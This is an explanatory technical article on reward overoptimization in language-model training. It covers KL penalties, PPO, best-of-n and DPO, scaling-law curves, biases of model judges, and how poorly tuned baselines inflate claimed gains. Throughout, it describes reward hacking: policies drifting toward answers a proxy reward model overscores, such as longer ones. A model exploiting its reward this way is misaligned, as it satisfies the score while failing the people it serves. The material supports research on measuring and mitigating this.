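# Which mitigations for reward overoptimization beat a well-tuned baseline

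## What is reward overoptimization, and how is a fix for it tested?

Reward overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model to raise a score that only approximates what they want. At first the score and the quality of the answers rise together, but then the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that has learned from human choices which of two answers people tend to prefer. Researchers have proposed many remedies. Whether a remedy beats ordinary training with well-chosen settings depends partly on how quality is measured, because true quality is hard to observe and the easier substitutes are flawed.

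### From human answers to a trained policy

The standard recipe is the one Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to train InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models built on GPT-3. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate those answers, which gives the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Next, the SFT model produces several answers to each prompt, people rank them, and the developers train the reward model on the rankings. Finally, a copy of the SFT model, now called the policy, answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, the three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 training prompts. The last set had no human labels, so the reward model was the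 only source of information about what people prefer during the final step.

The reward model gives each pair of prompt x and answer y a single score, r(x, y). It is trained using the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 1 point higher has about a 73% chance.

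Researchers call this learned model the proxy reward model, and its score the proxy reward. The gold reward is whatever measure stands in for true quality, usually human judgement or a much larger reward model, and training never optimizes it directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap", the true value of an answer minus its proxy score, and describes overoptimization as the policy drifting towards answers that the proxy scores too highly. Early in training, the policy's answers still resemble those the reward model was trained on, so its scores are fairly reliable. Later the answers no longer resemble that data, and the scores become less reliable. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

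### The KL penalty, PPO, best-of-n and DPO

The usual defence is to charge the policy for moving away from the SFT model. The policy then trains on a reduced reward:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the SFT model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, between the two models, measured in nats. The number β is the KL coefficient. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as it was under the SFT model, the logarithm is about 2.3, so the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the answer's reward at β = 0.1 and 2.3 at β = 1. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the SFT model but gives up some proxy reward.

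The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each answer's SFT probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If the SFT model gives two answers equal probability and their scores differ by 1, this policy favours the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1.

This training commonly uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and another network estimates the expected score. PPO then makes answers that score above the estimate more likely and those that score below it less likely, while limiting how much the policy changes in each update.

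Best-of-n sampling changes no weights. The SFT model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means more optimization. The KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. Deploying the method takes a lot of computation because every query requires n answers, but researchers can use it to probe a reward model without the complications of reinforcement learning.

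Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) took the formula for the best penalized policy and solved it for the reward, which equals β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, where the prompt term cancels. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the SFT model as the reference point, and the update is larger where the policy ranks the pair wrongly. DPO's β is equivalent to the KL coefficient.

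### A test in which a large reward model replaces the humans

Measuring overoptimization requires gold rewards at many points along many runs, and collecting that many human labels is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model in place of human labelers. This gold model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT work, scored pairs of answers written by the policy, and the answer with the higher score was marked as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n, and plotted the gold reward against the KL distance from the SFT model. They shifted the scores so that the SFT model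 averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance.

One of their examples shows the failure on a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy. At n = 10 the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But at n = 30,000 it picked a remark about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Single prompts are noisy, so the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

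For PPO, those averages followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the gold reward and d is the square root of the KL distance. α controls the curve's initial climb, and β, a fitted constant distinct from the KL coefficient, controls how sharply the curve bends down. As an illustration, the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5 give the following curve.

| KL distance | d | Gold reward R(d) |
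|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks where log d equals α/β − 1. Once log d passes α/β, the policy scores worse than the SFT model it started from. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy, while β shrank smoothly as proxies grew, so larger proxies tolerated more optimization before the gold reward began to fall. Best-of-n followed a slightly different curve, d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, so it was tested as a prediction, not only fitted. The PPO curve cannot hold near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

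Other groups have found the same hump. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it under standard PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, averaging over three seeds. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it for DPO and two related methods, which have no separate proxy. They trained models of three sizes at seven values of β on a summarization task, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Runs with a loose KL constraint did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. Gao's curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for the hump.

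The location of the peak also depends on how much preference data the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but could not state a clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL distance and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under this law, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL distance. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance. The experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the policy, so the result may not carry over unchanged to PPO. It still gives a reason to expect that a KL setting tuned on one dataset will be wrong for another.

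Gao and colleagues acknowledge that in the synthetic test, a proxy may match the gold model better than it would match human judgments. Reward models tend to resemble one another, and here the gold model and the proxies even shared an architecture. The test also cannot detect any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Final score, peak score and the gold-KL frontier

Researchers commonly use three measures from such curves to compare a mitigation with a baseline. The final score is the gold reward when the run ends. The peak score is the highest gold reward at any point during the run. The gold-KL frontier is the best gold reward reached at each KL distance. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about which method is better. In the invented runs below, method A is plain PPO and method B is a proposed fix.

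| Training step | A: KL distance | A: gold reward | B: KL distance | B: gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 9 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 16 | 1.1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 25 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.0 |

B has the higher final score, 1.0 against 0.4, but A has the higher peak score, 1.4 against 1.0. On the frontier they tie, with identical gold rewards at KL distances 1 and 4. B follows the same curve as A more slowly, and stopping A at step 200 would have given B's result in less than half the time. The KL penalty behaved the same way in Gao and colleagues' runs.

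Published work uses all of these measures. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares methods mainly by final gold score, using the KL penalty that gives each method its best final performance. The fairness of the comparison depends heavily on this choice. For DPO, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a frontier from models trained at four values of β between 0.01 and 0.5. The original DPO paper also plots a frontier, for a task of writing positive film reviews in which a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 runs, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL distance, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

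Each measure has a weakness. The final score depends on when the experimenter stopped. The peak score assumes that someone can see the gold reward and stop at the right moment, and the highest point of a noisy curve overstates the method's performance. The frontier is the hardest to improve artificially by slowing a run down, but it assumes that a given KL distance means the same thing for every method, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms. PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds distance without benefit. In Gao and colleagues' data, best-of-n climbed faster per nat of KL but PPO reached the higher peak, so which of the two looks better also depends on the measure.

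### Win rates from model judges

Outside synthetic experiments there is no gold model, so researchers report win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed opponent. Ouyang and colleagues used human judges, with their 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the opponent. Most later comparisons use a strong language model as the judge, which is much cheaper.

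Rafailov and colleagues checked such a judge in the DPO paper by asking people and GPT-4 to compare summaries from DPO and PPO. GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 67 to 70 per cent of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other (65 per cent). However, which method GPT-4 preferred overall depended on the prompt. When asked simply which summary was better, it preferred DPO's 47 per cent of the time, so PPO won. When asked to weigh conciseness as well, it preferred DPO's 54 per cent of the time, while people preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. The researchers had added the conciseness wording because the simple prompt led GPT-4 to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

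Bias towards longer answers is the best-documented fault of model judges. Longer answers often do contain more, and people tend to prefer them too, so length is a usable clue to quality until developers optimize for it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed GPT-4 opponent. Telling the opponent model to be as concise as possible cut its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50 to 22.9 per cent, and telling it to give as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3 per cent. A mitigation that lengthens answers can therefore appear to improve quality, while one that succeeds in shortening them can appear to reduce it.

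The length-controlled win rate is meant to remove this effect after the answers have been judged. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, which estimates how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as its opponent's. With this correction, the concise version scored 41.9 per cent and the detailed version 51.6 per cent. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with so few models the improvement was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

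The length correction is estimated by regression, and it is least reliable for methods that change length a lot. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model to learn how length affects the verdicts on that model's answers, and that AlpacaEval never checks for this. A mitigation that shortens answers uniformly leaves few long ones to learn from. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left its best ones unchanged. The resulting set had an ordinary win rate of only 3.7 per cent but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9 per cent. Adding a regularization term lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

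Controlling for length doesn't correct for a judge that shares the proxy's preferences. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was highest at the lowest KL coefficient tried, while scores on a set of school math problems dropped. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 was also the judge, so optimizing harder against the proxy was almost bound to raise the win rate.

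## How can a poorly tuned baseline make a method look better than it is?

A reported gain is the difference between the method's score and the baseline's, so a weak baseline can produce a gain even if the method is no better than a well-tuned baseline, and a better measure of quality doesn't correct for this. Researchers adjust a new method many times during development but often run the baseline with settings from an earlier paper or a software library's defaults. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) observe in *RainbowPO* that the many DPO variants are each claimed to outperform DPO, but fair and consistent comparisons are scarce.

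### Where weak baselines come from

Researchers sometimes copy a coefficient from another setup, but the best value depends on the data and the models, so a copied one can be badly wrong. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of copied settings on the LSTM, a recurrent network that often serves as a baseline. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. On the Wikitext-2 corpus, an LSTM with 24 million parameters reached a test perplexity of 76.3 with settings tuned on a different corpus and 65.9 with settings tuned on Wikitext-2. That difference slightly exceeds the gap between the best and worst of the three architectures they compared there. Copying the KL coefficient carries the same risk, since a β that suits a large preference dataset can let the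 policy drift too far on a small one.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) measured how much tuning β improves ORPO and ASFT, two relatives of DPO whose original versions have no β, which amounts to fixing it at 1. They first found the best learning rate at β = 1, then added β and tuned it. On a summarization task, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate from about 44 per cent, not far above the SFT model's 35.6, to 87.2 per cent. It raised ORPO's by 7.0 points. If ASFT at β = 1 had been the baseline on that task, a new method that only matched tuned ASFT would have appeared to be 43.4 points better. The effect was smaller on general instructions with an 8-billion-parameter model, where tuning β added 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO.

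Using the same penalty coefficient β for two methods can be unfair when their reward models have different scales. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward depends only on r/β, so tripling every score has the same effect as dividing β by three. Suppose a method averages five reward models whose scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5. The average has a standard deviation of only 0.77, so training on it at the same β is like training on a single model with β about 29 per cent higher. The averaged model will then seem to resist overoptimization even if averaging has removed none of the errors that matter.

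If every method is trained for the same fixed number of steps, the baseline can go past its peak. A method that only slows training then has the higher final score, as method B did in the invented runs of the first section. DPO can peak within its first pass over the data, and Wang and colleagues regard this early decline as intrinsic to training on preferences. The usual whole number of passes may therefore be too many for the baseline.

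A well-measured example comes from adversarial training, in which developers train an image classifier on images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, applied a standard version of this method to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The classifier's error rate under attack was 43.2 per cent at its best checkpoint but 51.4 per cent at the end of training. TRADES, a newer method that many regarded as a substantial advance, had a published error rate of 43.4 per cent, but that figure also came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES, its error rate was 44.1 per cent at its best checkpoint and 50.6 per cent at the end. The two methods were within a point of each other at both stages, so most of the apparent advance came from comparing a TRADES run that was stopped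 early with a standard run that had gone on too long.

A method can also beat its baseline but do worse than a simple alternative that nobody tested. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and altered training images. None did better than stopping early, except that adding unlabelled images helped at some checkpoints. For reward overoptimization, the simple alternatives include an earlier checkpoint, a larger β and a length penalty. Zhao and colleagues tested a more elaborate idea from some DPO variants, which require the preferred answer to beat the rejected one by a fixed margin. When they added this margin to DPO with β already at its best value, performance fell steadily as the margin grew.

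### The arithmetic of unequal tuning budgets

Trying more settings raises the best score a researcher can expect to find, even when the method is no better. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of each across settings follow the same normal distribution. A researcher tries 20 settings of the new method and 2 of the baseline, then reports the best score for each. On average, the best of 20 lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 2 lies 0.56 above it, so the new method looks 1.30 standard deviations better. If the standard deviation across settings is 3 points of win rate, the false gain averages 3.9 points.

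| Settings tried | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Advantage over a baseline tried twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.30 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.94 |

The new method, with its larger budget, also wins 91 per cent of the time in the example, because each of the 22 scores is equally likely to be the highest and 20 of them belong to it. The returns from extra tuning diminish quickly, so raising the baseline's budget from 2 settings to 10 would remove three quarters of the false gain.

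The exact figures depend on scores being normally distributed and trials being independent. If scores are instead spread evenly between a floor and a ceiling, the gap falls to 0.99 standard deviations. Neighbouring values in a sweep tend to give similar scores, so 20 of them count for fewer than 20 independent trials. The gap shrinks in both cases but doesn't disappear.

Part of the best score is luck and disappears when someone repeats the run. When Melis and colleagues retrained models with their best settings and new random starting weights, the original scores were better than the average rerun by about one standard deviation, roughly 0.4 points of perplexity on their smaller corpus. The rest of the score comes from good settings, which do produce a better model, and is misleading only when a researcher credits the method for it.

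Readers can rarely check for this problem. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) sampled 50 papers with experiments from a 2018 language processing conference. Of these, 74 per cent reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10 per cent reported how many settings were tried and 8 per cent reported the ranges searched.

### Expected best score against budget

Dodge and colleagues propose that researchers report a curve instead of a single best score. The curve gives the best score that one should expect to find after trying k settings chosen at random. Let F(v) be the probability that a single random setting scores v or less. The best of k settings is at most v only if all k of them are, so

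P(best of k ≤ v) = F(v)^k

The expected best score is the average of this new distribution, E_k = ∫ v dF(v)^k. If one setting in ten beats a certain score, a researcher who tries 2 settings has a 19 per cent chance of beating that score, and one who tries 20 has an 88 per cent chance.

The scores from a random search are enough to estimate the curve, so plotting it requires no extra training. With the N scores sorted from lowest to highest, the i-th score has weight (i/N)^k − ((i−1)/N)^k, and the weighted sum estimates the expected best score at k. If four settings scored 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the weights at k = 1 are equal and the expected best is the plain average, 0.60. At k = 2 the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best is 0.75.

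This estimate is slightly too low because it counts cases in which the same setting is drawn twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this biases it downwards for every k above 1. Averaging over only the six pairs of different settings gives an unbiased estimate of 0.80. The bias can matter when k is close to N. In one of their simulations with 25 settings, the simple estimate put the weaker of two networks ahead for budgets of 20 to 25. The usual 95 per cent bootstrap confidence intervals, which researchers build by resampling the observed scores, contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time at k = 20. A researcher who wants a reliable curve up to k = 10 should therefore try many more than 10 settings.

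At k = 1 the curve shows how well an average setting performs, and on the right it levels off near the best score found. The steeper the curve, the more the method depends on tuning. If two curves cross, the better method depends on the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues found such a crossing when they ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple classifier) and a convolutional neural network to rate the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for up to about 10 trials, and the network was ahead after that. The network needed about 16 trials to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5 per cent, and its best result in all 50 was 40.5 per cent.

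The same curve can show that a baseline's tuning budget was too small. Khot and colleagues introduced SciTail, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence supports another, and a new model that outperformed three others. Dodge and colleagues reran all four models with random searches. The weakest baseline, which counts overlapping words, matched its published score after an expected 2 trials, while the new model needed 20. With a larger budget, every model improved substantially on its published score, and which model ranked first depended on the budget. The original paper did not report its search ranges, so these estimates depend on the ones Dodge and colleagues chose.

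### Precedents in other areas of machine learning

Concern about weak baselines predates research on reward overoptimization. In 2017, Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and a cell found by automated architecture search (NAS). Both newer designs had better published results on the Penn Treebank, a standard text dataset, but the order changed when Melis and colleagues tuned all three with the same automatic tool until the results stopped improving. This took about 1,500 trials for a four-layer LSTM.

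| Architecture | Earlier published perplexity (parameters) | Perplexity after equal tuning (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM gained more than 10 points and the RHN only about 3. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may favour LSTMs, but think it more likely that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it extensively, which they call nearly unavoidable during development. They estimate that a difference of 1.0 is statistically robust, so the LSTM's small lead over NAS is real.

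Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, ran a similar test on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They compared seven versions on four image datasets, trying 100 random settings for each version on each dataset and taking the best checkpoint of every run. They then retrained the best settings for each version and dataset 50 times with new starting weights. They found no evidence that any version consistently outperformed the non-saturating GAN, one of the two original forms, and showed that a worse version could beat a better one if it had a larger tuning budget.

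Their scores do show differences between GANs, however. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of real and generated images and is lower for better models. On a dataset of faces, one of the newer versions scored 30.0 against 55.0 for the non-saturating GAN, but on handwritten digits it scored 20.3 against 6.8. Another newer version, WGAN, tied with the non-saturating GAN on digits and beat it on the other three datasets. WGAN's settings transferred less well between datasets, so its advantage was harder to obtain with a limited budget.

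*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that new optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training, had a smaller advantage when the baseline was well tuned. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Several of those papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe could make AdamW twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives, adjusting one setting at a time until no change helped. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and the advantage fell to 1.1 times for models of 1.2 billion parameters.

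Two findings from the same study also matter when comparing mitigations. Similar optimizers needed quite different values of the same setting. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. Rankings could also flip late in training, when the learning rate falls, so comparing methods at an intermediate step could favour one that would lose by the end.

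### Five conditions for a fair comparison

These cases suggest a standard for judging claims about mitigations. From here on, a fair comparison is one that meets the following conditions.

1. Both methods start from the same SFT model and use the same preference data and proxy reward model. If the mitigation changes the reward model itself, both reward models learn from the same data.
2. The researchers sweep the KL coefficient and the stopping point for the baseline, over a range wide enough that the best value doesn't lie at its edge.
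3. Both methods receive the same tuning budget, or the researchers report the budget of each.
4. The researchers choose settings on one gold evaluation and report results on another, with different prompts and preferably new training runs.
5. The comparison includes the simplest remedy for the same fault, such as a length penalty where the mitigation targets length.

The third condition is the hardest to define. Dodge and colleagues point out that an equal number of trials may not be fair, because methods have different settings to search and the community has already found good ranges for popular ones, which can help a baseline such as PPO. A trial can also require far more computation for one method than for another. At equal budgets, a new method with three coefficients may look worse than a baseline with one because it has a larger space to search. Lucic and colleagues accept this handicap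 as fair, since practitioners face it too, and *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) likewise counts the need to tune an extra coefficient as a disadvantage. That study also simulates a practitioner who spends part of a fixed budget on published settings and the rest on new ones, which takes existing knowledge into account.

A comparison can still be informative when the tuning budgets are unequal. If a method beats a baseline that had a larger budget, tuning the method more could only widen its lead. If the method had the larger budget, its lead could come from the method itself, the extra tuning or both. It therefore helps to know how many settings each side tried, even when the researchers didn't equalize them.

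### Can a baseline be tuned too well?

Supporters of a mitigation can object to the second condition. In a synthetic experiment, the researcher can choose the β and stopping point that maximize the gold reward, which a developer can't see in practice. A mitigation that doesn't need the gold reward could lose to a baseline tuned this way and still be more useful in a real deployment.

Selecting on one evaluation and reporting on another removes only the advantage that comes from luck. Rice and colleagues picked their best checkpoint on the test set itself, so their error rate of 43.2 per cent is somewhat too low. The error rate varied by about 0.4 points over the last five passes through the data. With that much noise, even the luckiest of 200 equally good checkpoints would look only about 1.1 points better than it was, while the gap between the best checkpoint and the end of training was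 8.2 points. The rest of the gap comes from knowing roughly when to stop training.

Real developers can get some of this knowledge by having people compare a policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent. With 400 prompts, the win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a 60 per cent win rate from 50 per cent, but not 52 from 50. Testing ten combinations of β and stopping point would take 4,000 comparisons. A developer who ran them would avoid the worst settings but not find the exact peak, so the resulting baseline would fall somewhere between an untuned one and one selected on the gold reward.

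Mitigations usually have coefficients too, such as the weight on a variance penalty in a reward model ensemble, and researchers who tune these on the gold reward give the mitigation the same unrealistic advantage. Researchers should use the same information to select settings for both methods. A mitigation that beats a baseline selected on the gold reward has passed a harder test than it would face in deployment. One that loses may still help developers who can't do much tuning, if it works at most settings.

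For this reason, a second baseline is useful, tuned only with what a developer would have, such as a β carried over from another dataset or a few hundred human comparisons. In the invented runs of the first section, the proposed fix ended at 1.0. Stopping plain PPO 100 steps before or after its peak would give 1.0 or 1.1, so a developer whose labels can locate the peak to within 100 steps doesn't need the fix.

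## How far does tuning the KL penalty alone go?

A fair comparison gives the baseline its best KL coefficient and stopping point, so the more those two settings can achieve, the harder the baseline is to beat. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 limit the policy's KL distance from a reference model, while many other kinds of regularization were published and then dropped from the next model in the same line of research.

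Human ratings of InstructGPT models were poor when the KL coefficient β was 0 or 2, and best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02. The PPO runs also included updates on ordinary pretraining text, which help a model keep its earlier skills, so β needed tuning even with another safeguard. A baseline with β at 0 or 2 would have been easy for a new method to beat.

However, tuning β could not repair every kind of damage. PPO had lowered the models' scores on some standard language tests, such as reading comprehension. In a separate sweep on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the developers left out the pretraining updates and raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times their default. The reward fell sharply, and the test scores were still lower than before PPO. Giving the pretraining updates enough weight did restore the scores on two reading tests.

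### The penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty in a synthetic set-up where they could measure the gold reward. They used PPO with several KL coefficients to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size. Runs with different coefficients had the same gold reward at the same KL distance, so the penalty left the gold-KL frontier unchanged. Without a penalty, the KL distance kept growing throughout training. With a large penalty, both the KL distance and the gold reward levelled off. The penalty therefore determined how far along that frontier a run got, much as stopping the run early would.

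At the same KL distance, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy rewards than runs without one, but no measurable gain in gold reward. A developer watching only the proxy would have concluded that the penalty had improved the model. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold, Gao and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to 0 in all their other experiments.

They also warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the drift away from the SFT model, so an explicit penalty may have less effect.

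The result may not hold for other optimizers, because KL distance grows at very different rates under different optimizers. In unpenalized PPO, each update starts from the previous policy, and the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n sampling it grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against comparing optimizers by KL.

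Early stopping is a cheap baseline. A sweep of β needs a full training run for each value, while a single unpenalized run with saved checkpoints covers a whole range of KL distances. Gao and colleagues' curve also indicates how accurately a developer must choose the checkpoint. If d\* is the distance at which R(d) = d(α − β log d) peaks, the peak height is βd\*, and substituting d = c·d\* gives

R(c·d\*) / R(d\*) = c(1 − log c)

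This ratio doesn't depend on α or β. KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and c is approximately the number of training steps divided by the best number of steps.

| Training length relative to the best (c) | Share of the peak gold gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 99.5% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
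| 2.0 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |

Missing the best point by 10 per cent loses almost none of the gain. Training for twice as long as needed loses more than a third of it, while training for half as long loses 15 per cent, so a developer who is unsure should stop early. These percentages depend on the formula. If the curve is quadratic in d, as it was for best-of-n, the whole gain is lost at twice the best distance.

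### The optimal policy and the scale of the reward

The first section stated the best policy under the penalty without deriving it. The derivation is short and helps to explain why a penalty and an early stop can have the same effect. For a single prompt x, the policy maximizes

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

where both sums run over all possible answers y. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

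−β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_SFT(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, but it doesn't sum to 1. Let Z(x) be its sum over all answers, and let π\*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The objective then becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) gives a compact version of the same derivation.

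Each value of β also corresponds to a limit on the KL distance, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) sets out formally. If the best policy at some β lies 10 nats from the SFT model, no policy within 10 nats has a higher proxy reward. An ideal sweep of β therefore finds the highest proxy reward available at each distance. This fits the higher proxy rewards in Gao and colleagues' penalized runs, but it implies nothing about the gold reward.

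In an idealized model of training, stopping a run early is equivalent to choosing a larger β. Suppose training proceeds in rounds, each of which reaches the penalized optimum, and each round after the first uses the previous round's policy as its reference in place of the SFT model. After two rounds the policy is proportional to π_SFT exp(r/β) exp(r/β) = π_SFT exp(2r/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that k rounds at β lead to the same optimum as one round at β/k. A long run therefore passes through the same policies as a sweep of β from strict to loose.

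The solution also confirms that β only has meaning relative to the scale of the reward. Doubling every score turns exp(r/β) into exp(2r/β), which is the same as halving β. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because the constant cancels in Z. Without a penalty, the scale hardly matters, because Adam, the usual algorithm for updating the weights, is insensitive to it.

Suppose two reward models rank all answers identically, but on the SFT model's answers, model A's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and model B's have a standard deviation of 1. Researchers train a policy on each with β = 0.1. If the SFT model gives two answers equal probability and their scores are one standard deviation apart, the optimal policy under B favours the higher-scoring answer by exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1. Under A, the ratio is exp(20), or about 485 million to 1. The researchers would have to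 raise β to 0.2 for A to get the same optimum as B.

If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best policy's KL distance is σ²/(2β²), which is 200 nats for A and 50 for B. A normal distribution is unlikely to fit scores that far out, so the fourfold ratio matters more than the exact figures. The formula also makes d proportional to 1/β, so the table above applies roughly to errors in β too. Halving the best β would keep about 61 per cent of the peak gain, and doubling it about 85 per cent.

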